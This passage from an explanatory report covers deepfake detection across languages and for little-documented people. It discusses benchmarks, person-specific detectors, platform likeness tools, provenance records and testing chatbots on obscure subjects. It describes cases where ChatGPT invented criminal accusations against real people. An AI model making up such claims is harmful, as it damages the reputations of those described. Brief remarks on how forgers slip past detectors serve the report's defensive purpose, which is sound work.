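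AASIST3 detected nearly all the Danish fakes and almost none of the Welsh ones, even though the same synthesiser, Piper, produced both. Borodin and colleagues conclude that language itself affects detection. However, they used each synthesiser's default voice for each language, so the voice changed with the language and may account for some of the difference.

### Detection rates without genuine speech

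More seriously, the study contains no genuine speech, so a detector that flagged every recording would score 100% in all 66 languages. AASIST3 tends to flag too many recordings. At the threshold the researchers set for it, it wrongly flagged about 41% of the genuine recordings in the six older collections.

SSL-AASIST's result in Chechen could therefore mean that it detects Chechen fakes very well or that it treats all Chechen speech as fake. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 Chechen voice notes are fake and the detector catches all 50. The value of an alarm then depends on how often the detector also flags the 950 genuine notes, a rate the study could not measure.

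| Share of genuine notes flagged | Genuine notes flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 48 | 51% |
| 40% | 380 | 12% |
| 90% | 855 | 6% |

Borodin and colleagues deliberately left out genuine speech. If they had added recordings from another collection, a detector could have scored well by telling the two collections apart, for instance by differences in their microphones. A valid test would need genuine recordings that match the fakes in language, speaker, text and recording channel, and few small languages have such recordings.

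A newsroom can roughly estimate the detector's false alarm rate itself. It could collect 40 voice notes that people in the official's district are known to have recorded, send them through the same messaging app, and run the detector on them. If the detector flags 16, its false alarm rate is about 40%. Even if it catches 80% of fakes, an alarm only doubles the odds that a note is fake (0.8/0.4 = 2).

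### A competition that included genuine speech

In *AT-ADD*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a competition they organised that measured false alarms. Its speech track covered 96 languages. Competitors trained their detectors on fakes from 20 generators, and the organisers tested the detectors on 27 other kinds of fake. The test also included genuine recordings from phones, smart glasses and car systems. The winning system had a macro-F1 of 90.7%, and the fifth-placed one 83.7%.

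The test contained at least 20 genuine and 20 fake clips in each of 58 languages, enough to score each of those languages separately. The rank correlation between the number of training clips in a language and the average score of the top five systems was only 0.21. Average scores still rose with the amount of training data.

| Training clips in the language | Languages | Average score, top five systems |
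|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 26 | 81.7% |
| 100 to 999 | 26 | 82.8% |
| 1,000 or more | 6 | 86.8% |

The winner gained 1.7 points between the lowest group and the highest, while the other four gained 3.5 to 7.5. A good design can therefore remove most of the disadvantage of a small language, at least in this competition. Xie and colleagues warn that the mix of generators, sources and recording conditions also differed between languages, so neither the correlation nor the group averages isolate the effect of training data.

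The top five systems caught nearly all the fakes from most generators, but on average only 73% of those from BigVGAN, a program that turns a compact description of sound into audio. They also had trouble with fakes that had been played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, which a forger can do with just two phones. They caught 83% of these in one set and 87% in another.

False alarms were a bigger problem, mostly on the organisers' own recordings and a collection called 3D-Speaker. The top five systems wrongly flagged between 20% and 83% of the genuine 3D-Speaker recordings. The fifth-placed system had the highest rate, which can't be seen from its overall score of 83.7%. A checker should therefore ask a vendor for the false alarm rate on material like the voice note, as well as for results by language.

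### Separating language from other changes

Three other studies help separate the effect of language from the effects of new generators and recording conditions. In *XMAD-Bench*, Ciobanu, Hiji and colleagues (2025) trained six detectors separately in each of seven languages. They first tested the detectors on new speakers, using the same sources of recordings and fakes as in training. The three detectors in the table below were at least 99.7% accurate on this test in every language. They then tested the detectors on genuine speech from a different collection and fakes from different generators. The table gives accuracy on this second test, where guessing would score 50%.

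| Language | wav2vec 2.0 | ResNet-50 | Whisper-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 75% | 25% | 53% |
| English | 70% | 54% | 91% |
| German | 95% | 97% | 73% |
| Mandarin | 71% | 67% | 77% |
| Romanian | 78% | 76% | 76% |
| Russian | 62% | 34% | 94% |
| Spanish | 95% | 90% | 71% |

All these losses occurred without any change of language. They also had little to do with how much data a language has, since wav2vec 2.0 did better in Romanian than in English. ResNet-50 was right only a quarter of the time in Arabic. Its AUROC there was 0.30, so it tended to give genuine recordings higher fake scores than it gave fakes.

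To isolate the effect of language, the researchers trained the detectors on Arabic, German, Romanian, Russian and Spanish and tested them on English and Mandarin. When the test material came from the same collection as the training material, five of the six detectors were still over 98% accurate. But these are only two languages, both rich in data, so the test cannot show how well the detectors would work in a language with less data, such as Yoruba.

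The version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on five languages was 89% accurate on new material in English and Mandarin. The versions trained on English or Mandarin alone had scored 70% and 71%. Variety in the training data may have helped more than a matching language. Part of the gain could also come from familiar generators, because the program XTTSv2 made some of the fakes in both the five-language training set and the Mandarin test set.

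The Romanian results also show that a good detector can perform poorly when its threshold is badly set. The Whisper-based detector was only 76% accurate on new Romanian material, but its AUROC was above 0.99. With a better threshold, its error rate would have been about 2%. A few dozen local recordings of known origin may therefore be enough to repair some detectors by resetting their thresholds, but they would not help one like ResNet-50 in Arabic, which ranked the recordings wrongly.

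Huang and colleagues' SpeechFake tests suggest that language alone need not affect detection much. They trained two detectors on English and Chinese and tested them in 46 languages, using the same speech generators throughout. The table gives the detectors' equal error rates after the longer of two training runs.

| Detector | English | French | Hindi | 37 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.6% | 9.7% | 20.3% | 4.9% |
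| AASIST with a multilingual speech model | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The multilingual speech model was pretrained on unlabelled speech in many languages before it was trained on any fakes. With this pretraining, the detector made almost no errors in languages for which it had no labelled examples. Pretraining was not enough by itself, because the same detector had a 12% error rate in Hindi after the shorter training run.

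This detector has the same design as SSL-AASIST, which caught only 11% of English fakes in Borodin and colleagues' study. The results differed because of the training examples and the generators. The design worked in dozens of unfamiliar languages when the generators were known, but it failed with unknown generators even in English, the language in which developers have the most data.

Kim and colleagues found a larger effect of language when detectors were trained on few languages. They trained detectors on genuine and fake speech in some of six languages (Hindi, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay) and tested them on the rest. Averaged over six speech models, the equal error rate was 4.1% when they left out one language and 14.7% when they left out five. Leaving out more languages also reduces the amount of training data, which probably accounts for some of the rise.

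Similarity between languages mattered too. When the researchers trained a detector based on a speech model called MMS on one South Asian or South-East Asian language, its error rate was 2.9% on the other language from the same region and 10.5% on languages from the other region. With two training languages, the error rate on the remaining four was 8.7% if both came from the same region and 3.9% if they came from different regions. Developers who cannot cover every language should therefore choose languages that differ from one another.

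The researchers also tried to remove the language signal. A separate program describes the language of each recording with a list of numbers, **g**. Using only genuine speech, they learned a table of weights, **W**, that predicts a recording's features from **g**. They then subtracted the predicted part from the recording's features, **x**:

**x** − **gW**

What remains after the correction should depend less on language and more on how the recording was made. The correction needs no examples in the new language. It reduced average error rates by 9% to 17%, which left most of the difficulty in place. With one training language, for example, the rate fell from 14.7% to 12.4%.

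### Video

Video detectors show a similar pattern, though the evidence covers fewer languages. For *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) recorded 496 volunteers speaking English, German, French, Italian or Spanish into their own webcams. They made almost 380,000 fakes from about 20,000 genuine clips, using 11 programs to alter the picture and four to clone voices.

None of the five languages was consistently the hardest. The best detector, SpeechForensics, had AUROCs from 0.78 in Italian to 0.84 in Spanish. All five languages have plenty of data and use the Latin alphabet, so the study doesn't show how well video detectors work on Yoruba or Khmer.

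The forger's method mattered far more. SpeechForensics learns from genuine videos how lip movements and sound fit together, and treats a poor fit as a sign of a fake. This worked best on fakes that also had a cloned voice. The table compares its AUROC on those fakes with its AUROC on fakes that kept a person's real voice.

| Program that altered the video | Cloned voice | Real voice |
|---|---|---|
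| PersonaLive | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| AvatarForcing | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| MuseTalk | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| LatentSync | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| KeySync | 0.67 | 0.44 |

SpeechForensics did no better than guessing on videos made with LatentSync and KeySync that used real voices. Fluent speakers also mistook about two-thirds of a sample of these clips for real, although the figure for each tool rests on only 30 clips. Genuine sound is therefore not evidence that a video's picture is genuine.

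The study also compared the detectors' performance by sex and ethnicity. SpeechForensics had an AUROC of 0.81 for White participants and 0.75 for everyone else, the largest gap of any detector. Most of the other gaps were below 0.04, and detectors trained on the DeepSpeak dataset had gaps below 0.02. The bias depends on the detector and its training data.

### Failures in real investigations

Benchmarks use files that researchers chose and prepared. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers who have a suspicious file with forensic experts. Its cases show how detectors fail in practice, but not how often, because people send in files they have already found difficult.

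In Sudan, a leaked walkie-talkie transmission seemed to capture military leaders ordering attacks on civilians, but detectors could not determine whether it was AI-generated. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak explain that radio audio often occupies different frequencies from the recordings used to train detectors. The tools could therefore fail because of the format alone, even without a sophisticated fake. The experts reported low confidence rather than a definite verdict.

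In Ghana, the tools returned uncertain results for a suspected deepfake video of a political figure. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) attributes this partly to compression and partly to the person's darker skin. Messaging apps and social networks compress files to save space, which can erase the small flaws that detectors look for and add new ones. The file may change again each time someone forwards it to another platform.

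In Cambodia, some tools could not analyse an audio clip that seemed to capture a former prime minister ordering an assassination, because they did not support Khmer. The clip was also noisy and heavily compressed, so support for Khmer might not have been enough. In other cases, loud music covered the speech in a recording said to be of Georgia's president, and overlapping voices obscured a phone call involving an Indian politician. A detector that gives one result for a whole file can also be wrong when the recording mixes genuine and fake speech.

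Genuine material can be just as hard to verify. When a video showed a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana making controversial promises, the candidate dismissed it as a deepfake. The experts confirmed that it was authentic but found it difficult to present evidence, because failing to detect manipulation does not prove that there was none. The large crowd, the sign language interpreter and footage from several camera angles made the video convincing, but a voice note from a village has no such supporting details.

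WITNESS used such cases to develop the TRIED benchmark, a checklist for developers and buyers of detection tools. They can use it to assess whether a tool handles compressed and noisy files, works across languages and groups of people, explains its results, and is affordable and usable for the people who need it. The checklist also covers whether the tool fits into a wider investigation, which might include a detector built for one known person. It does not produce an accuracy score. anlen and Wojciak want tools to state which kinds of material they can analyse and to warn users when a file falls outside that range.

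Many tools give only a percentage or a verdict of real or fake, and fact-checkers told WITNESS that they find the percentages hard to interpret. A detector can output "87% likely to be AI-generated" for a voice note in a language and format that were not in its training data. If a vendor cannot show test results for compressed phone recordings in Yoruba or a similar language, the checker should record the detector's result as inconclusive, whether the verdict is real or fake. The original file from the phone and the account of the person who made the recording would be better evidence.

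## Checking recordings of, and statements about, a particular person

A general detector ignores whose face or voice a recording is supposed to contain. If a checker has genuine recordings of the village official, software can compare the suspect recording with them. Recent methods need about ten short videos or 20 to 30 photographs, which a private person could supply. The comparison helps most with compressed video and wholly synthetic faces, but the best general detectors still do better on clean video.

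### From known recordings to a verdict

Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026), in *CUPID*, describe a video detector that works in four steps.

1. The checker collects ten genuine videos of the person, and the software takes ten frames from each.
2. The software fits a three-dimensional face model to each frame and flattens its surface into a picture in which the nose, for example, is always in the same place. A neural network turns each picture into a list of 192 numbers. It has learned from genuine videos of more than 5,000 other people to give pictures of the same person similar lists.
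3. The software takes ten frames from the suspect video and compares each with all 100 known frames. The similarity of two lists is 1 if they are identical and lower if they differ.
4. If the highest of these 1,000 similarities reaches a threshold, the software classifies the video as genuine.

If **r** stands for the list from a known frame and **t** for the list from a suspect frame, the score is:

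*S* = max (**r** · **t**)

A genuine video therefore needs only one frame that closely resembles a known frame, so it helps to have known videos made in varied conditions. With one frame per video, using ten known videos instead of one raised AUROC by 0.11 on one dataset and 0.07 on another. Taking more frames from the same videos made little difference, so ten short clips from different days would be more useful than one long interview.

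The threshold is harder to set for someone who is little documented. In Affatato and colleagues' tests, the average of CUPID's accuracy on genuine videos and its accuracy on fakes was 88.3% with a separate threshold for each person and 83.0% with one threshold for each dataset. Both figures are optimistic because the researchers used the thresholds that worked best on the test videos. Nobody is likely to have a collection of known fakes of the official from which to choose a personal threshold. But the best thresholds for different people were close together, so one chosen using videos of other people may work tolerably well.

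The same team's newer detector scores each of a person's genuine videos against that person's other genuine videos (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026), in *MOTIF*). If those scores have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, a suspect video's score becomes:

*z* = (*S* − μ) / σ

Suppose the official's genuine videos score 0.80 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A suspect video that scores 0.70 is 2.5 standard deviations below that average, which is a reason for suspicion. This calculation doesn't require any fake videos, but it does require more than one genuine video, because a single one has nothing to be compared with.

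### From hours of footage to a few photographs

Early methods needed far more material. *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2019) modelled the facial expressions and movements typical of one person when speaking. A leader might, for instance, habitually raise the chin while frowning. An impersonator whose movements drive a fake is unlikely to reproduce these combinations.

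*Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022) builds on this technique but acknowledges that the approach may be practical for a few world leaders with hours of video online and is otherwise impractical. Mannerisms also vary with the occasion, so a model based on formal speeches could flag a genuine unscripted interview as fake.

Having more images of a person does not guarantee much better detection. Rahman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Individualized Deepfake Detection Exploiting Traces Due to Double Neural-Network Operations*, collected about 32,000 images of 45 public figures, or roughly 700 each. Their detector passes a suspect image through a network that imitates face-swapping software. This changes a genuine image noticeably but has little effect on an image that has already been through such software. The method raised AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.94.

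The Identity Consistency Transformer reduced the requirement to ten images per person. A face swap usually replaces the inner face and leaves the outer face, such as the jawline, unchanged. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Celebrities from DeepFake with Identity Consistency Transformer*, trained a network to describe each part separately and measure whether both belong to the same person. This works without reference images. When reference images are available, the software also finds the person in them whose outer face is most similar to the suspect one, and compares the two inner faces. It then finds the person whose inner face is most similar and compares the outer faces.

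When the collection of known images was too small, this version did worse than the version that used none. Dong and colleagues suspect that the software was retrieving the wrong person. If the village official is not enrolled, the closest match may be a celebrity with a similar jaw. The software gives less weight to a poor match, using this formula, where *x* is the distance to the match:

weight = 1 / (1 + *e*^((*x* − 0.5)/0.5))

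A close match at a distance of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.65, and a poor match at 1.2 still gets 0.20. A comparison with a stranger can therefore make a genuine picture of the official more likely to be judged fake.

VIPGuard, described in *Guard Me If You Know Me* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2025), checks photographs. It uses an image-reading language model trained to compare facial details such as eye bags, lip thickness and moles. The model then learns a compact code for each protected person, using 20 to 30 genuine photographs of them. The table compares these methods with alternatives that use no known images of the person. The VIPGuard rows average the results for seven face-swapping programs and seven programs that generate whole faces.

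| Method and test | Known material per person | AUROC with it | AUROC of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity Consistency Transformer, five video collections | 10 images | 0.96 | 0.87 (same network, no known images) |
| VIPGuard, face swaps | 20–30 images | 0.99 | 0.94 (Effort) |
| VIPGuard, wholly synthetic faces | 20–30 images | 0.97 | 0.75 (CDFA) |
| CUPID, original video quality | 10 videos | 0.89 | 0.95 (LipForensics) |
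| CUPID, heavily compressed video | 10 videos | 0.86 | 0.71 (RealForensics) |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Some of the gains may also be overstated. Dong and colleagues took their known images from the same collections as the test videos. Lin and colleagues designed their own test around 22 people, and two of the 14 programs that made its fakes had also supplied training examples.

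VIPGuard performed much worse with one known photograph of a person than with 20 to 30. On four face-swapping programs that appear in both tests, its average AUROC was 0.81 with one photograph and 0.99 with 20 to 30. Having fewer photographs may not explain the whole drop, because the two tests used different people and the one-photograph version skipped the last stage of training.

### Fakes that match the person

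CUPID has an advantage on compressed video because the shape of a face survives compression better than the small flaws that general detectors rely on. This matters for any video that has been sent through a messaging app.

A forger can evade a face comparison by altering only the mouth in a genuine video of the official. CUPID's tests excluded such fakes because the face is still the official's. MOTIF adds a separate analysis of lip movements, but its AUROC on one set of these fakes was 0.64, against 0.96 for the general detector LipForensics. Both performed close to chance after heavy compression. A checker whose file has not been heavily compressed should therefore run a general detector as well.

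People who differ from those in the training data may get less protection. CUPID scored 0.79 on a dataset of Korean speakers, compared with 0.88 on a set of mostly recent fakes from another collection. Affatato and colleagues suspect the cause is the small number of Koreans in its training data. But MOTIF, trained on the same collection as CUPID, scored 0.95 on the Korean dataset, so describing the face differently may remove much of the problem.

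These detectors analyse faces, so none of them can check the official's voice note. Voice comparison could, but voice clones are made to match the speaker, so a good match is weak evidence that the note is genuine. A clear mismatch between long, clean recordings would be stronger evidence that it is fake.

### Whether fame protects people

Dong and colleagues state that most face forgeries involve politicians, celebrities and corporate leaders, because their pictures are easy to find. Rahman and colleagues also describe public figures as the most frequent victims. Neither paper includes a count of cases, and fakes of famous people are more likely to be noticed and reported. Still, forgers benefit from the same material that checkers use.

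Forging a recording of someone often takes less reference material than checking one. Many current programs can imitate a person from one photograph or a short voice sample, while detectors work better with many varied examples. The people most exposed may be those with a little material online, such as a profile picture and one speech, which is enough to copy them but too little for a good comparison.

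Someone with nothing online can still supply known recordings when a dispute arises, but the accused has an interest in the result. If the voice note is genuine, the official could speak unnaturally in the recordings they supply so that the note doesn't match them. Recordings that other people made before the accusation are safer, such as a resident's video of a village meeting.

### Who can use platform likeness schemes

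Some platforms now search for fakes of people who enrol. YouTube scans each new upload once for enrolled faces and lists possible matches for the enrolled person to review. To enrol, someone must be over 18, own or manage a channel, submit a government identity document and record a short video selfie. The service is not available in every country. YouTube builds its template from the selfie and the person's own uploads, so someone who has uploaded many videos can provide more reference footage than a newcomer can.

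Access has widened quickly, as Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, recounts.

| Date | People who gained access |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | A few named testers, including MrBeast and Marques Brownlee |
| October 2025 | The first wave of creators in YouTube's Partner Program |
| March 2026 | A pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists |
| April 2026 | Talent agencies, management companies and the entertainers they represent |
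| May 2026 | Creators aged 18 and over |

The Partner Program had about 4 million eligible creators, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18*. Android Authority reports that the latest expansion treats virtually any eligible user as a creator, so people no longer need to be famous to enrol. The village official could enrol if YouTube offers the service in Nigeria and the official has a channel and the right documents.

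Enrolment does not cover older uploads, and YouTube warns that the system can miss fakes or flag genuine footage. YouTube also considers whether a video is parody or satire before removing it. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reported in March that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal. Harmful fakes may have been rare, or the system may have been missing them.

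Since August 2026, an enrolled person's claim can block a YouTube video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim on grounds that include consent, public interest and the absence of AI alteration (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). This gives victims a stronger remedy, but it also creates a risk when the disputed event is little documented. An official could claim that a genuine video of a bribe is fake, and the villager who uploaded it would then have to contest the claim.

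Voice protection is newer. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, reported in September that YouTube was also using voice to make matches more accurate. On 4 December, YouTube announced that it now detects AI-simulated singing voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). Neither measure would find a voice note that people forward privately in a messaging app.

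Other platforms offer less than YouTube. TikTok was testing a similar tool for creators in July 2026 (Priyadarshini, 2026, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*). In 2024, Meta began comparing faces in suspected scam advertisements with the profile pictures of public figures.

### Provenance records

A provenance record documents where a file came from, so it works equally well for recordings of a president and of a village official. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from the industry group C2PA. When a camera that supports the standard takes a picture, it computes a short code from the file's contents and signs the code with a secret key. Changing the picture changes the code, so anyone who checks the signature can tell that the file has changed since the camera signed it. Editing software can add its own signed entries to the record.

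Content Credentials can help only if someone used a device equipped to add them. Leica released the first camera with them built in in 2023, and Google added them to photographs from its Pixel 10 phones in 2025. An ordinary voice note from a cheap phone has no such record, so the lack of one is almost no help in judging whether the note is genuine.

Platforms must also preserve and display the record. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube indicated to viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description.

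A valid signature can also mislead. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer got the camera to sign an image it had not captured. Even a secure phone could correctly sign a recording of a cloned voice played through a loudspeaker. A record that includes the time, place or device could also expose a resident who secretly recorded the official.

### False accusations by chatbots

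A chatbot can damage someone's reputation without any fake recording. Three cases show how such accusations come to light.

**Brian Hood**, the mayor of a rural Australian shire, had helped expose a bribery scandal. In 2023 constituents told him that ChatGPT's answers described him as one of the culprits and said he had gone to prison. His lawyers threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation, but he dropped the matter in early 2024 without going to court.

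In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described Mark Walters, an American radio host, as an alleged embezzler. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. The court found, among other things, that the journalist had not believed the answer, that ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent.

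Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence, and it included correct details about his home town and children. The privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, arguing that OpenAI had broken the European rule that personal data must be accurate. The authority had not announced a decision by late 2025.

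Holmen's case fits the finding that models invent facts about people who rarely appear in their training text. Hood's is different, because newspapers had reported his part in the scandal. ChatGPT connected him with the right events but gave him the wrong role.

These cases do not show how often chatbots make such accusations. Most answers are private, so the people they describe seldom see them. Hood learned of the accusation against him from constituents, Walters from a journalist's enquiry and Holmen by asking a chatbot about himself. Few people who discover such an error have the money or the will to pursue a complaint, and those who do complain have usually suffered an especially shocking error. Nobody records how many times a chatbot answered correctly about similar people.

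An AI system can draw more complaints about people it describes more accurately. Suppose users ask about a celebrity a million times and 0.1% of the answers contain a false accusation, which makes 1,000 such answers. If users ask about the village official ten times and 30% of the answers contain one, that makes three. The celebrity is far more likely to find out and complain, although each answer about the official is 300 times as likely to contain a false accusation.

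### The privacy cost of a remedy

Private people may reasonably not want more data collected about them, even though that is the most obvious remedy for thin data. YouTube keeps an enrolled person's name, video selfie and face template for up to three years after their last sign-in, unless they withdraw consent. TechRadar reports that creators disliked having to provide a government identity document. To find enrolled people, YouTube also has to scan the faces of everyone else in new videos, including children, though it discards those scans immediately. If someone stole an enrolled person's template, the victim could not replace their face as they would a password.

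Some detectors need less intrusive data collection than others. VIPGuard's last training stage uses fakes of the person it is meant to protect, which its operator has to generate. CUPID and MOTIF need no training on the person, so a newsroom could borrow ten videos of the official after the accusation appears, run the comparison on its own computer and then delete them. It would not need to keep a permanent database of villagers in case one of them was accused.

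Correcting a chatbot raises a similar problem. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write the name of Brian Hood, a mayor. Blocking a name requires no new information about him, but it also cuts off answers about other people with the same name.

Web search can replace some invented claims with facts. By the time noyb filed its complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer, though noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model. Seeking a correction also made Holmen better documented, because searches for him now find news reports of his complaint, which repeat the accusation in order to deny it.

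A company could instead keep a register of verified facts about private people. To protect everyone, it would have to hold names, family details and perhaps criminal records for millions of people nobody may ever ask about, and a leak could do more harm than the errors the register prevented. For someone like the official, a chatbot that replies "I don't know" when it finds no reliable source avoids the false accusation without collecting personal data.

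## Measuring whether a tool fails obscure subjects

Published scores seldom show whether a tool asked about an obscure person, such as a village official, would decline to answer or invent something. Badhe and colleagues note that industry leaderboards rarely break results down by group. They cite research showing that a medical imaging model can match the best average scores while consistently failing on a clinically important minority of cases. Anyone who needs a score for obscure subjects usually has to measure it themselves.

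Suppose a newsroom in south-western Nigeria wants to use a chatbot to look up facts about officials. It first tests the chatbot on 1,000 recent questions from its reporters, asked in Yoruba, and a program checks the answers against the newsroom's records.

| Officials | Questions | Marked right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 950 | 855 | 90% |
| Local | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 875 | 87.5% |

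The overall score is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%, so local officials hardly affect it. If the chatbot got every question about them wrong, it would still score 85.5%. The separate figures suggest a gap of 50 points, but the newsroom needs a better test to tell how much of it is real.

### Choosing one kind of obscurity

A local official may have less press coverage than a head of state, work in a smaller language and have taken office more recently. If the newsroom asked about presidents in English and councillors in Yoruba, it could not tell which difference caused a low score. It therefore varies only the amount of press coverage, asking every question in Yoruba and only about people who took office before the chatbot's training cutoff.

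The measure of obscurity has to be independent of the chatbot's answers. If the newsroom called an official obscure whenever the chatbot failed to answer, the obscure group would do badly by definition. The newsroom could instead count how many articles in a few newspaper archives name each official, and finalize the counts before running the test.

Different measures can put the same subject in different groups. In Braslavski and colleagues' data, English and Chinese page views correlated at 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for car models, but barely at all for natural disasters. The newsroom should therefore count articles in both Yoruba and English.

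The best measure also depends on what the tool relies on. Article counts suit a chatbot working from memory. The number of independent, reliable pages a search returns is more relevant for a chatbot that searches the web. For a voice detector, a tester would want to know how much labelled speech its developers had in the speaker's language and from the same kind of phone.

The list of subjects should come from a source that includes obscure people, such as an electoral commission's register of councillors, because a list drawn from Wikipedia would omit most of them. The newsroom should keep officials in its sample even if no articles have been written about them.

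### Forming groups and choosing questions

The newsroom now has to decide where to divide the two groups. Jung and Gonen called a concept rare if it had at most 15 matches in their text collection and common if it had at least 500. Leaving out the middle makes the contrast clearer, but it excludes partly documented subjects, whose familiar names may make a model too confident. A tester with enough time should add a middle group, such as members of a state assembly.

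The groups should be about the same size, even if users ask about one far more often. The pilot's questions matched actual use, so only 50 were about local officials. The newsroom can draw 300 officials from each group and ask one question about each. If it also wants an overall score, it can weight the two results by 95% and 5% to reflect actual use.

Researchers can ask every group the same questions or collect separate questions from each group. When comparing languages, they can translate one set of questions, as Ahmad and colleagues did in their test of eight languages. This isolates the effect of language but leaves out local knowledge. Questions collected from speakers of each language cover what those speakers want to know, but one group's questions may be harder than another's.

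A developer looking for the cause of a gap should start with identical questions. A newsroom deciding whether to use a tool needs native questions, because it will never ask most of the translated ones. If the newsroom can run both sets, comparing the results helps show how much of the problem comes from language and how much from missing local knowledge.

The newsroom can use the same question templates for everyone, even though the facts differ from person to person. It asks a third of the questions about the office a person holds, a third about the year they took office and a third about their party.

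### Finding the true answers

For local officials, the true answers will mostly come from council minutes, gazettes, election returns and people who know the area. Two staff members should look up each answer separately, preferably in different records, and note the date it was true. Datta and colleagues dropped questions about heads of government from their test because many answers in their source were out of date. Local posts may change just as often and have fewer people correcting the records.

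The newsroom will have to drop some questions because the records conflict or are missing, and it should report how many it dropped from each group. If it keeps only the local officials with complete, consistent records, it will probably keep the best-known ones, and the test will overstate the chatbot's accuracy.

The marker should also write "unverified" when nobody can confirm a statement, such as the chatbot's claim that an official once taught at a school. Counting such statements as false would lower the chatbot's score on obscure subjects just because their records are thin.

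### Asking about things that do not exist

Looking up hundreds of local facts is slow. A quicker test is to ask the tool about invented things, because the tester needs no records to check the answers. The tool should respond that it has no information about them, so any information it supplies is an error.

Jung and Gonen tested whether abstention rates on invented concepts are a good proxy for those on rare, real ones. They compared the rates in 64 settings, combining eight models, four kinds of question and two sets of concepts. The rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare concepts and 0.322 with those on common ones. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation they account for, about 57% for rare concepts and 10% for common ones.

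The proxy is good enough for a first comparison of tools but not for estimating an error rate, because two sets of rates can be strongly correlated even if one is always much higher than the other. The test also measures only whether a tool abstains, not whether it knows anything about real local officials. The newsroom should include some questions about well-known people to check that the tool does not abstain on every question.

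Jung and Gonen checked their invented concepts against a text collection that ends in 2023, so a few may have become real since then. For a small test, they suggest checking each name with a web search instead. Newly invented names are better than published ones, because a later model may have seen the published ones in training.

Invented subjects are a weaker test of a chatbot that searches the web. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helped chatbots abstain, probably because the search found nothing. A search for a real but obscure official is more likely to find a namesake or a copy of the accusation, which could mislead the chatbot.

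Inventing people is also risky, because a made-up Yoruba name could easily belong to a real person. The newsroom can invent an institution instead and ask the tool, for example, who chairs the water board of a village that does not exist.

### Protecting private people

A test that asks about real local officials should cover only their public duties. Reporters should not type the bribery accusation and the official's real name into a commercial chatbot as a test, since the company may store the conversation. The same accusation against an invented council would test how the chatbot handles unsupported claims.

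Publishing the test questions can also do harm. Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that models are especially prone to reproduce rare training examples word for word, so a later model could repeat private details from a public test set. The newsroom can publish its question templates and group totals but keep the names and answers offline, which also stops developers from training on the answers and spoiling the test.

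### How translation and marking can create a false gap

A test that handles obscure subjects badly can make a tool seem to fail them. Datta and colleagues checked for two such faults in their test of hallucination detectors across languages.

Speakers of German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu examined 600 of the translations from English and judged about 90% correct, ranging from 80% to 96% depending on the language and topic. Most errors were typing mistakes or variant spellings of names. Some other translation programs had done worse during selection, turning the company name Future Shop into the Hindi for "shop of the future".

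The researchers also checked their marking rule, which counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. A person reviewed 750 of Llama-70B's answers and found that the rule was right in over 95% of English cases but just over 88% of cases in the other languages.

Outside English, the rule erred mostly by marking right answers wrong when the model had spelled a name differently. In English, it typically erred by marking wrong answers right when the question already contained the reference answer. For example, the model gave Hancock as the seat of Houghton County, Michigan, where the reference answer was Houghton. The rule marked this right because the answer included the words "Houghton County".

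Errors like these can produce a large gap in measured accuracy between two languages even when a model does equally well in both. In this example, the model is right 60% of the time in each language.

| | English | Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Right answers marked wrong | 0% | 20% |
| Wrong answers marked right | 10% | 0% |
| Answers marked correctly overall | 96% | 88% |
| Measured accuracy | 64% | 48% |

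The marking rule is nearly as reliable as the one Datta and colleagues used, yet it creates a gap of 16 points from nothing.

This cannot completely explain their real gaps. Llama-70B scored 86% on capitals in English and 37% in Bengali, 49 points lower. The marking rule was wrong on 10% of the English answers they checked and 18% of the Bengali ones. If every English error had raised the score and every Bengali error had lowered it, the true scores would be 76% and 55%, a gap of 21 points. Faulty translations, which affected 6% of the Bengali questions checked, could reduce the gap to 15 points. These limits are approximate because each check covered only 50 items, but the model probably did do worse in Bengali.

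The newsroom's program has a similar fault. Yoruba speakers check the 50 pilot answers about local officials and find that 10 of the 30 marked wrong were right but left out tone marks or used another accepted spelling. The true score is 30 out of 50, or 60%. They find no such errors in the answers about well-known officials, whose names have standard spellings in the press, so the gap falls from 50 points to 30.

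### Correcting for marking errors

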